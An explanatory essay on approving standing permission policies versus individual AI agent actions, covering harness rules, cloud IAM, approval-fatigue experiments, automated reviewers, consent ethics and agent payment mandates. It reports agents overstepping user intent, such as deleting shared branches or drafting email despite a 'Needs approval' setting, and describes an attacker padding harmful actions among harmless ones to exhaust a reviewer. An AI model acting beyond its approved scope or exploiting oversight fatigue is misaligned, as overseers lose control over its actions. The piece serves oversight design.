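# Approving standing policies instead of individual agent actions, and how that fails

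## Agents, permissions and what a person can be asked to approve

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out what the model proposes. Its tools may let it read and delete files, send email, spend money or change the settings of a cloud account, so whoever runs the agent has to decide which actions to allow. Under per-action approval, a person allows or denies each action just before it runs. Under a standing policy, a person approves a set of rules in advance, and the software uses them to allow each later action, block it or refer it to a person. Most commercial agents combine the two, and users have come to rely more on policies as agents take on longer jobs. Approving a policy is quicker than approving a thousand actions, but a policy only describes the actions it covers, and the person who approves it has usually not seen what they would do.

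### From a model's reply to an executed action

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it called the harness. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tool calls in it, sends back the results and repeats this until the work is done. A tool call is a request to run something. It names a tool, such as the command line, and gives the tool's inputs, such as the text of a command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness checks permissions when the call arrives, before the call has changed any files. It can then run the call, refuse it or hold it until a person answers.

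Anthropic has published the order of these checks for its coding agent, Claude Code. A tool call first passes through hooks, small programs that an organisation can write to inspect calls. Claude Code then compares the call with the deny rules and the ask rules, applies the session's general permission mode, and looks for a matching allow rule. It asks a person, or code that a developer has written to answer in the person's place, when an ask rule matches or when no other step has decided whether the call can run. A call that an allow rule approves runs without anyone being asked. These checks happen outside the model, and Anthropic notes that instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts but do not change what Claude Code permits.

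### One task, approved in two ways

Suppose a company keeps its files with a cloud provider and has an agent delete log files more than a year old. The storage consists of separate, named areas: `logs-web` holds records of visits to the website, `logs-payments` holds records of transactions, and `contracts` holds signed contracts.

Under per-action approval, the first request is to delete the file `logs-web/2024-03-07.gz`. The person can check the date in the name, open the file if in doubt, and answer. That answer covers only one file, so the next request is to delete the file for 8 March. If the website writes one log a day, a year's backlog means 365 requests, enough to cause approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests.

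As a standing policy, the same permission is a single line that lets the agent delete anything in storage areas whose names start with "logs-". The person reads it once, before the agent has chosen any files. The line names no files and leaves out the task's "more than a year old" condition. It can cover many deletions because it uses a wildcard, a symbol, usually an asterisk, that matches any name. Written as `logs-*`, the rule covers `logs-web`, `logs-payments` and any storage area someone creates next month with a name that starts the same way.

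### What the approver sees, and when

A single dialog in Claude Code can offer three kinds of approval that differ greatly in scope. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent proposes to run a project's tests, and the prompt shows a short description and the exact command, `npm test`. The user can refuse, approve this one command, approve it and stop the questions for `npm test *`, or approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's later actions.

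Someone who approves a single action sees the command before it runs and can stop it. This is the most concrete form of approval, but it gives the person limited information. The prompt for `logs-web/2024-03-07.gz` shows the file's name but not what it contains or that a colleague still needs it. The model may have written the description beside the command, and Joshi warns that a dangerous command can then come with a calm explanation. He proposes putting the harness's own warning above the agent's words.

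A plan comes earlier than a request to approve a single action, and it covers more. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes out the changes it proposes, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user agrees. For the storage job, a plan might list the areas to clean, a cut-off date and the space that the deletions will free. It also gives the user the reasons and the order of work, which no single command contains. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can then review each edit separately or let the session continue in auto mode. Approving the plan changes the session's mode, and that mode and the existing rules together govern the actions that follow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single-action requests. Part of the gap may have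 nothing to do with danger, since a developer can reject a plan just because the design is poor.

A person who approves a standing policy sees a pattern before the actions exist, and usually sees nothing more afterwards. Joshi distinguishes three scopes for an "always allow" answer: the exact command, every command that starts with the same words, or everything a tool can do. In Claude Code, answering yes to `npm test *` saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Anthropic offers that answer only where the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. The prompt shows the rule as a pattern, though, and a person can read `npm test *` without being able to list the commands that match it.

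An automated reviewer is a model that decides on each action in the person's place, again just before the action runs. Products give the reviewer different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic has since added facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent, receives the exact request and a compact transcript that typically includes tool output.

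The person who turns on such a reviewer approves its criteria before any particular action comes up. Many users will not have done even that deliberately, because auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026. The default criteria block "Mass deletion on cloud storage", which would cover at least a bulk version of the storage job. In a similar case, which Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match their names and issued a delete. The reviewer is meant to block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

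In Codex, an automated reviewer handles requests that would otherwise have paused for a person. OpenAI states that it does not run for actions already allowed, so the standing policy determines which actions it examines. Claude Code also applies narrow allow rules before review, but in auto mode it sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Most coding agents use three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching action run without approval, an ask rule requires a person to approve each matching action, and a deny rule blocks matching actions. A Claude Code rule is a tool's name followed by a pattern for the tool's input in brackets. In rules for command-line commands, the words before the first asterisk determine how much the rule covers. For example, allowing `git log *` lets the agent read the history in Git, a program that tracks versions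 of code, while allowing `git *` lets it run any Git command.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if another is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command of the tool for operating Amazon's cloud. This includes `aws s3 ls`, a harmless listing of storage areas, even if a separate allow rule names that exact command. The storage company can therefore allow deletion in `logs-*` and deny it in `logs-payments`, but it cannot deny deletion everywhere and make an exception for `logs-*`. To allow deletion in `logs-*` without allowing it elsewhere, it has to leave other deletions out of its rules, and in the mode that prompts for approval of each action, a person then has to decide on those.

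An agent has a policy before its user writes one. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, such as `ls` to list files and `cat` to print their contents. The user cannot edit this set but can override it with ask or deny rules.

Codex works in much the same way but uses different names. Each rule is marked allow, prompt or forbidden, and the strictest applies when several match, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, which labels the feature experimental. The rules cover commands that would run outside the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. When a line chains several simple commands, Codex checks each one, so a rule that allows `git add` does not also allow a deletion chained after it. Codex may also propose a new rule when it asks for approval of an action, so the agent can write the first draft of a policy that will restrict it. OpenAI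 advises users to review these suggestions carefully before accepting them.

### The parts of an IAM statement

Outside the agent there is usually a second set of rules. IAM, short for identity and access management, is the system by which cloud providers decide who may do what to which resource. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy contains one or more statements, and AWS evaluates them whenever a user or program makes a request. The storage rule, as a statement, looks like this:

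```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::logs-*/*"
}
```

A statement's principal is the account, user or role it applies to. A role is an identity that a program can take on for a job. The storage statement lists no principal because the company attaches it to the agent's role, which AWS then treats as the principal. The effect is either allow or deny. The action is the operation, here deleting a stored file. The resource is whatever the operation may touch. The long string stands for every file in every bucket whose name starts with "logs-", where "bucket" is AWS's word for a storage area. A statement can also have a condition that limits the circumstances in which it applies. In one of AWS's examples, only users who have signed in with a second proof of identity can open a confidential bucket. The storage statement has no condition, so it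 applies at any hour and to files of any age.

An IAM statement's effect cannot be set to work like an ask rule. A person decides what to allow or deny when writing or attaching the policy, and is not asked again when later requests arrive. They do not have to read the policy's code, since AWS provides a visual editor for building policies.

If the storage agent works through a coding harness, both the harness and IAM have to allow a deletion. The harness compares the text of the command with its patterns, while IAM controls the operation itself, whether the request comes from a web page, a command line or a program.

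The security standard for judging such permissions is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions the work needs. AWS recommends starting with a minimum and adding more as needed, which it considers safer than starting with loose permissions and tightening them later. It also describes the looser approach, in which a company starts with wildcards, monitors which permissions its users and programs use, and then writes narrower policies. For the storage agent, least privilege would mean permission only to delete log files more than a year old, a limit that `logs-*` does not express.

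### Where people already approve policies

People routinely approve policies. Administrators do it when they assign a cloud role to an employee or a program, and phone users do it when they let an app use their location from then on. People often connect a mail account to another service through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in an account at another without receiving the password. The consent screen lists kinds of access, not the individual messages the service will later read or send.

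Chatbots that act in connected accounts have adopted similar settings. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, which amount to allow, ask and deny rules. Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. They attribute it to an automated reviewer that the user cannot switch off. Writing rules by hand is common among users of coding agents. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026.

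Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said that AI in their organisations now decides and acts without sign-off in cases that needed a person's approval a year earlier. The figure is self-reported, and it counts every sign-off that has disappeared, whether or not a policy replaced it. Many organisations may not have replaced sign-off with a policy. When respondents were asked for two main controls over AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control.

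## Why approving every action wears the approver out

Per-action approval protects people only if they read the requests. A coding agent can send its user dozens or hundreds of requests a day, most of them for routine commands and many while the user is busy with something else. This leads to approval fatigue. People also approve dangerous requests for reasons other than fatigue, and sending fewer requests would not address all of those reasons.

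### Why people approve without looking

Suppose the storage agent has asked 200 times to delete a log file. It then asks to delete a signed contract, and the person approves. If they read the early requests closely but now only skim them, they approved this one because of approval fatigue.

They may instead have stopped noticing the dialog. This is habituation, a weakening response to something that repeats in the same form. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research in which people's response to a security warning dropped by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Their attention recovered after a break, and warnings that changed in appearance slowed the decline. A new design can therefore help with habituation, but it does little for someone who has no time to read.

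Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats it as separate from the fatigue that repeated requests cause. A reviewer with this bias would approve a deletion because they assume the agent had a good reason, and could make that mistake on the first request of the day. Reviewers who over-trust a system stop keeping their own understanding of the task, so they cannot tell when the system is wrong.

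Approving quickly can also be a reasonable habit. After 200 safe requests, it makes sense to expect another, and checking each one closely would take hours. But research on visual search shows that people miss more dangerous items when they rarely see one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were made rare, the share that people missed rose from about 10% to 30% or 40%. People could still tell targets from harmless items about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. In several of these experiments, the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A developer who approves a hundred commands and sees nothing break gets similar feedback.

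Doctors and nurses have a comparable problem with alerts in medical software. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to test two explanations for it. One was that clinicians were overloaded, in which case they should accept fewer alerts when many arrived at once or when many were repeats. The other was that they were growing used to the alerts, in which case they should respond less to a new alert over the months after its introduction.

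The records fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the extra reminders caused the drop. Ignoring an alert also differs from approving an agent's action, although a quick click lets the person get on with the work in both cases. Ancker and colleagues suggest removing repeated alerts, which for an agent would mean no longer asking about the 201st log file.

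### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on approval fatigue with coding agents. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which they did in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

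The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught six of them, about 5%. So in this experiment, asking a person to check what the reviewer allowed would have added little protection.

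Testers also did worse later in sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert it. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they could account for part of the drop.

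Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, trusted the agent, or not understood what the command would do. Sending people fewer prompts would at best bring them back to that early rate.

How often people expect danger probably also affects how many unsafe actions they catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed agent actions each, half of them unsafe. Even with so few decisions and such frequent danger, the 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe actions. The 45% they caught is more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught, but the two studies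 used different tasks and people, so the gap is not a clean measure of the effect of expectations.

People can also miss a problem while working hard to find one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

### How far the experiment carries over to real work

The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose. A developer might read a command more carefully if it could erase their own database, in which case the 13.6% is too low. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and people at work have deadlines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. The experiment cannot show which influence is stronger.

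Anthropic also sells the alternative, automated review. It published the results in the announcement that made automated review the default, which also promotes longer autonomous sessions that use more of its product. The headline comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which gives some reassurance that it doesn't block indiscriminately.

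Those earlier tests also included a harder set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, often because it identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

The reviewer did much worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as a clean-up request that did not specify which of several resources to cover. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer never examines. Among the 160 actions it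 did examine, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues tested a version from the spring and chose ambiguous cases, so the 81% does not predict how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use. They also did not test people on the same tasks. Still, Anthropic's experiment tested only whether the reviewer blocks blatantly dangerous commands, which is easier than deciding how far a vague request extends.

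Anthropic analysed real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The way the safety system selected sessions could also have affected the two groups differently.

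On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps will not make them behave safely. He also pointed out that the reviewer would have let through the other 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic itself still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that serve real customers.

### What a 97% approval rate means

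Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. Earlier in 2026 it had reported 93%. The company interprets the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users review requests carefully. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, so a 97% rate would mean that most refusals were for other reasons, such as a command being safe but unhelpful. If one request in ten is dangerous, a person who approves 97% must be letting through at least 70 of every 100 dangerous requests. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many requests were dangerous, so an experiment with planted commands is more informative than a log of clicks. The rise from 93% to 97% may likewise have happened because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, not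 because users became less careful.

### When people switch the prompts off

Some users respond to frequent permission prompts by turning some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, and many users also write allow rules to avoid prompts. These choices are standing policies too, and skipping all checks is the broadest one possible.

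*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports about agents misusing the files they can reach. The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, and most come from pages where users report software problems. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 show a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

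Human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both.

In one of their examples, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt shows a shell script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it does not, edits the file and then searches the result. To judge the request, the user has to find the one part that changes anything. The same dialog offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files directly, so someone tired of reading such scripts can approve a much broader rule with one more keystroke. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

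Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Their counts are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the reports do not always explain why automatic approval was on. Public reports also over-represent disasters, and nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval ended well. Human review was not the main problem in this collection. Harness failures contributed to 218 reports and model errors to 168.

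Even so, no one was looking at the individual actions in the 80 reported cases, which shows that approval fatigue can occur without a careless click. An organisation that relies on per-action approval may find that its employees have already replaced it with a policy that permits everything.

### Attention as a limited budget

Asking a person to approve more actions could make an agent less safe if each request uses up some of that person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect. It compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. One sends the person five actions a day and the other sends 500. By the 300th routine request, the second guard's reviewer may be approving everything, even though most people would call that guard safer.

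In the model, the guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches their capacity, C. After that, each further review lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For review number n, the chance is:

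```text
chance of catching = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance of catching one then falls to 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired person approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand, most of them deliberately difficult, and looked for the one that let the least danger through:

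| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the person | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a person with a capacity of 25, the best guard sends 80 of the 125 actions. Sending all 125 raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 42% to 57%. So many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting partly because the guard is poor at scoring difficult cases.

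An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. If a cautious guard sends 88% of routine actions to the person, then after 50 harmless actions the person has answered 44 requests and approves the harmful one 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the person has answered 13 requests by then and still catches the harmful action. That protection lasts until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

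These results come from a simulation, and Turan says that he did not study people. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result that reviewing everything is worse than reviewing less follows from that assumption. The model also leaves out recovery, although research on warnings suggests that attention returns after a break. Its definition of danger is open to dispute. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in different roles, it marked 45 as safe in the role of a cautious reviewer and 87 in the role of a pragmatic one.

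Turan's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. If real users start that low, saving their attention will bring much smaller gains than those in Turan's table. His model still shows how asking a reviewer about a harmless action can make the next dangerous one harder to catch, an effect that is easy to overlook.

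### When tired approvals become training data

Careless approvals could also affect future agents through a feedback loop described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by user behaviour, including how often users disapprove. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Later users then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals strengthen the same tendency, even if nobody intends it.

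Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not demonstrate it in an agent. Their indirect evidence includes research in which users preferred chatbots that agreed with them too readily. The loop also depends on developers treating approvals as a sign of quality. A developer could weaken it by checking whether approved actions were correct, or by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

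Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operators are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The concern about skills also applies to standing policies, since someone who approves a rule once gets even less practice at judging actions.

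### One careful decision in place of hundreds

The strongest argument for standing policies is that they let people make one decision when they have time to make it well. Someone writing a rule can look up an unfamiliar command, ask a colleague and try the rule on a few examples. Few people would do that for each of 365 requests to delete a log file. The software then applies the rule the same way to every request, however tired the user is. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement.

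A policy also doesn't have to be perfect to improve on what people do now. Careful per-action approval may well be safer than a rule, but the 1,053 testers did not review actions carefully, and many users have turned the prompts off. For those users, even a rough policy that blocks the worst actions would be better. The benefit does depend on the rule being right, because the software applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a good one.

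In the storage example, a rule that allows deletion only in `logs-*` would let the agent delete the 200 log files without prompting the person. The rule does not cover the signed contract, so if the agent tried to delete the contract, the person would see one unusual request instead of the 201st in a row.

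## Whether approving a rule approves every action under it

Once the company has approved the `logs-*` rule, the agent can delete old logs without anyone reviewing each deletion. Suppose it also deletes last week's payment log. The rule permits this, although the approver never saw the file's name and would have refused if asked. A defender of standing policies could still argue that a person oversaw the deletion, because a person approved the rule that allowed it.

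### The argument in five premises

A person oversees an action, in the sense that matters here, if they have judged it acceptable with enough information to judge well, and if that judgement decides whether it runs. The case for treating policy approval as oversight then goes as follows:

1. The approver knows what the policy permits.
2. The policy permits little that the work does not need.
3. The features the policy can express are the ones that make an action acceptable.
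4. Actions that are acceptable one by one stay acceptable together and later.
5. The approver's rules settle cases in advance.

Therefore, whoever approved the policy has overseen each action under it.

Approvers need to know the permitted set, meaning every action the policy would allow, because they cannot judge an action they do not know they are allowing. An approver who can recite the rule but thinks `logs-*` covers only website logs has made no judgement about payment records, even though the rule covers both.

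Even an approver with that knowledge may accept a policy that is too broad. They may realise that the agent could delete last week's logs and approve the rule anyway, because the job concerns old files and they expect the agent to leave new ones alone. They have then predicted what the agent will do without deciding that deleting new logs is fine. A policy limited to what the work needs does not depend on such predictions. The premise allows a policy to permit slightly more than the work needs, but the conclusion covers every action under the policy, so the conclusion strictly follows only if the extra permissions are harmless.

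A rule can sort actions only by features the software can test. The storage rule tests the operation and the file's name, which don't show whether a lawyer needs the file for a court case. If two old logs have similar names and a lawyer needs one of them, the rule treats both deletions alike. A narrower wildcard would reduce excess permission but would not help here, because the work requires deleting old logs and their names don't show which one to keep.

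The premise about combinations and time is needed because the software checks each deletion separately, under a rule approved earlier. Two storage areas might hold copies of the same log. Deleting either copy is harmless, but deleting both destroys the record. A colleague might also create `logs-legal` next month and keep evidence there, which the person approving the rule today could not have considered.

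Finally, the approver must have made up their mind about the cases the rule covers. People sometimes discover what they want only when they see a case. An approver might allow the deletion of all old logs, then find one from the day of a security breach and want to keep it. When they approved the rule, they had a view about typical logs but had not decided about that one.

If all five premises hold, the approver would say yes to every file, so asking about each one would change nothing. For year-old website logs, that would satisfy most people. But what someone would have approved is still different from what they did approve, and philosophers have examined this difference closely in the case of medical consent.

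### Agreeing to an act under one description

People consent to an act "under a certain description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it. A man may agree to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination without agreeing to the same touch for another purpose. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues that a person who consents to a proposal does not automatically consent to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific aspects, because consent, like belief, is an attitude to a proposition. Someone can believe that their neighbour is honest without believing that the local burglar is honest, even if the neighbour is the burglar.

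The storage rule has all three. Because `logs-payments` exists, the rule implies that the agent may delete payment records. Deleting the payment log for 30 November is a more specific version of what the approver agreed to. A possible consequence is that the accounts team cannot close its books for the month. The approver may not have thought of any of this. O'Neill gives the example of a patient who agrees to a genetic test but does not understand what a positive result would mean, and so has not consented to receiving the bad news.

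Someone who leaves a rule in place for months has not necessarily accepted what the agent does under it, because they may not have noticed what it is doing. This is especially likely with an allow rule, since its purpose is to let actions run without telling anyone. O'Neill rejects this kind of argument from tacit acceptance in medicine, because it could turn everything a person fails to protest against into something they agreed to.

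But O'Neill's point also counts against per-action approval. A prompt to delete `logs-web/2024-03-07.gz` is also a description of the action, and the person who approves it may not have agreed to destroy the only record of a break-in. Both kinds of approval leave out details of the act, though they differ in how much.

In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that consent cannot be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. For example, donors to biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for research, cannot agree to each study when they give a sample, because researchers have not yet designed most of the studies. Donors can give broad consent to a kind of research, as an approver does with a standing policy, or researchers can return to them for each study. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill argues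 that consent is valuable because it gives assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person, and that debates about generic and specific consent do not directly address this.

By that standard, the storage rule should be judged by whether its description misled the approver. Describing `logs-*` as permission to "clean up old logs" would mislead them, since the rule contains no age limit. Adding "including payment logs, and files of any age" would correct the description without narrowing the rule. The approver could then refuse the rule, or accept it knowing the risk.

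The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient consents to treatment of their own body, while a person who approves a storage rule may be deciding about records that colleagues and customers depend on. The approver is giving an agent authority to act for the company, and separate legal rules govern how far that authority extends.

### Authority that stops short of the words

In the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers, the "principal" is the person they act for. The term means almost the opposite in IAM, where it refers to whoever receives the permission.

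Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. The agent must hold that belief at the time of acting and base it on what the principal has said or done. Suppose the company gives a human assistant the storage rule as a written instruction to delete anything in areas whose names start with "logs-". If she finds a log that the company's lawyers are using, she has no good reason to believe that the company wants it deleted, so she has no authority to delete it, even though the wording of the instruction covers it.

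Authority can also extend beyond the words of an instruction to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school materials, gives the example of an instruction to fix a car's brakes. The instruction would plausibly authorise ordering the parts, but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Likewise, the assistant could open a log to check its contents before deleting it, whereas a software agent whose only permission is the storage statement could delete the log but not read it.

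An assistant's authority can end without anyone withdrawing it, if circumstances change so much that she should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If a customer sues the company and she learns that the old logs are evidence, she has to stop deleting them. The IAM statement has no such condition, so AWS would keep allowing the deletions until someone changed the company's policies.

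The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, so these rules do not apply directly to software. They do suggest that an agent can exceed its authority while staying within its policy, because the policy determines only what the agent is able to do, and its authority depends on the approver's evident wishes.

Agency law doesn't require approval of each act, either. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an employee taking a commission from a supplier. The consent can cover a specified type of transaction if such transactions could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. But the agent must obtain it in good faith and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, including facts the agent should have known. This standard would often be demanding for coding agents that draft their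 own allow rules. For example, an agent proposing `logs-*` would have to disclose that the pattern includes payment records.

### Two ways to approve a purchase

Payments are a harder test because a seller also relies on the approval. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Its first version described two signed records a user could give. A cart mandate approves a finished basket, with the exact products and price. An intent mandate sets out in advance what the agent may buy while the user is away.

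In AP2's example, a user asks for two tickets to a July concert in Las Vegas, as close to the main stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. The user signs this as an intent mandate and leaves. When tickets go on sale, the merchant finds that three kinds of seat meet the criteria. It can ask the user to choose one and sign a cart mandate, or it can fill the order with the cheapest tickets that qualify.

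Suppose the user ends up with two back-row seats for $300, when seats near the front were available for $900. The user agreed to buy two tickets for less than $1,000, but not to buy back-row seats when better ones were within budget. Agency law supports this conclusion, because a human assistant would know that the user wanted to be near the stage and so could not reasonably believe that the user wished her to choose the cheaper pair.

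The two approaches give different answers when the instruction leaves something out. Suppose the only remaining seats are behind a pillar. The user never considered an obstructed view, so on O'Neill's account they have not consented to one. A human assistant who knew that the user cared most about being in the hall might still have authority to buy the seats, because her knowledge of the user can fill a gap in the instruction.

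The current version of AP2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the two forms of approval closed and open mandates. With an open mandate, the user approves a set of constraints, and the agent later signs the finished purchase on the user's behalf. Ordinary software, not a language model, checks that the purchase meets the constraints. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten kinds of constraint, including permitted merchants, acceptable items, a price range, a total budget and a range of payment dates. None of them can express "as close to the main stage as possible". The user could list acceptable tickets by their product codes, but might not know the codes before the sale opens. Developers can define new kinds of constraint, but a merchant whose software does not recognise one must treat it as unmet.

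Other parts of the design bring a mandate closer to real oversight. Before the user signs, the agent must restate what it thinks the user wants. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how far circumstances can change. The mandate's limits also cap the loss if an attacker takes control of the agent through instructions hidden on a web page. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks.

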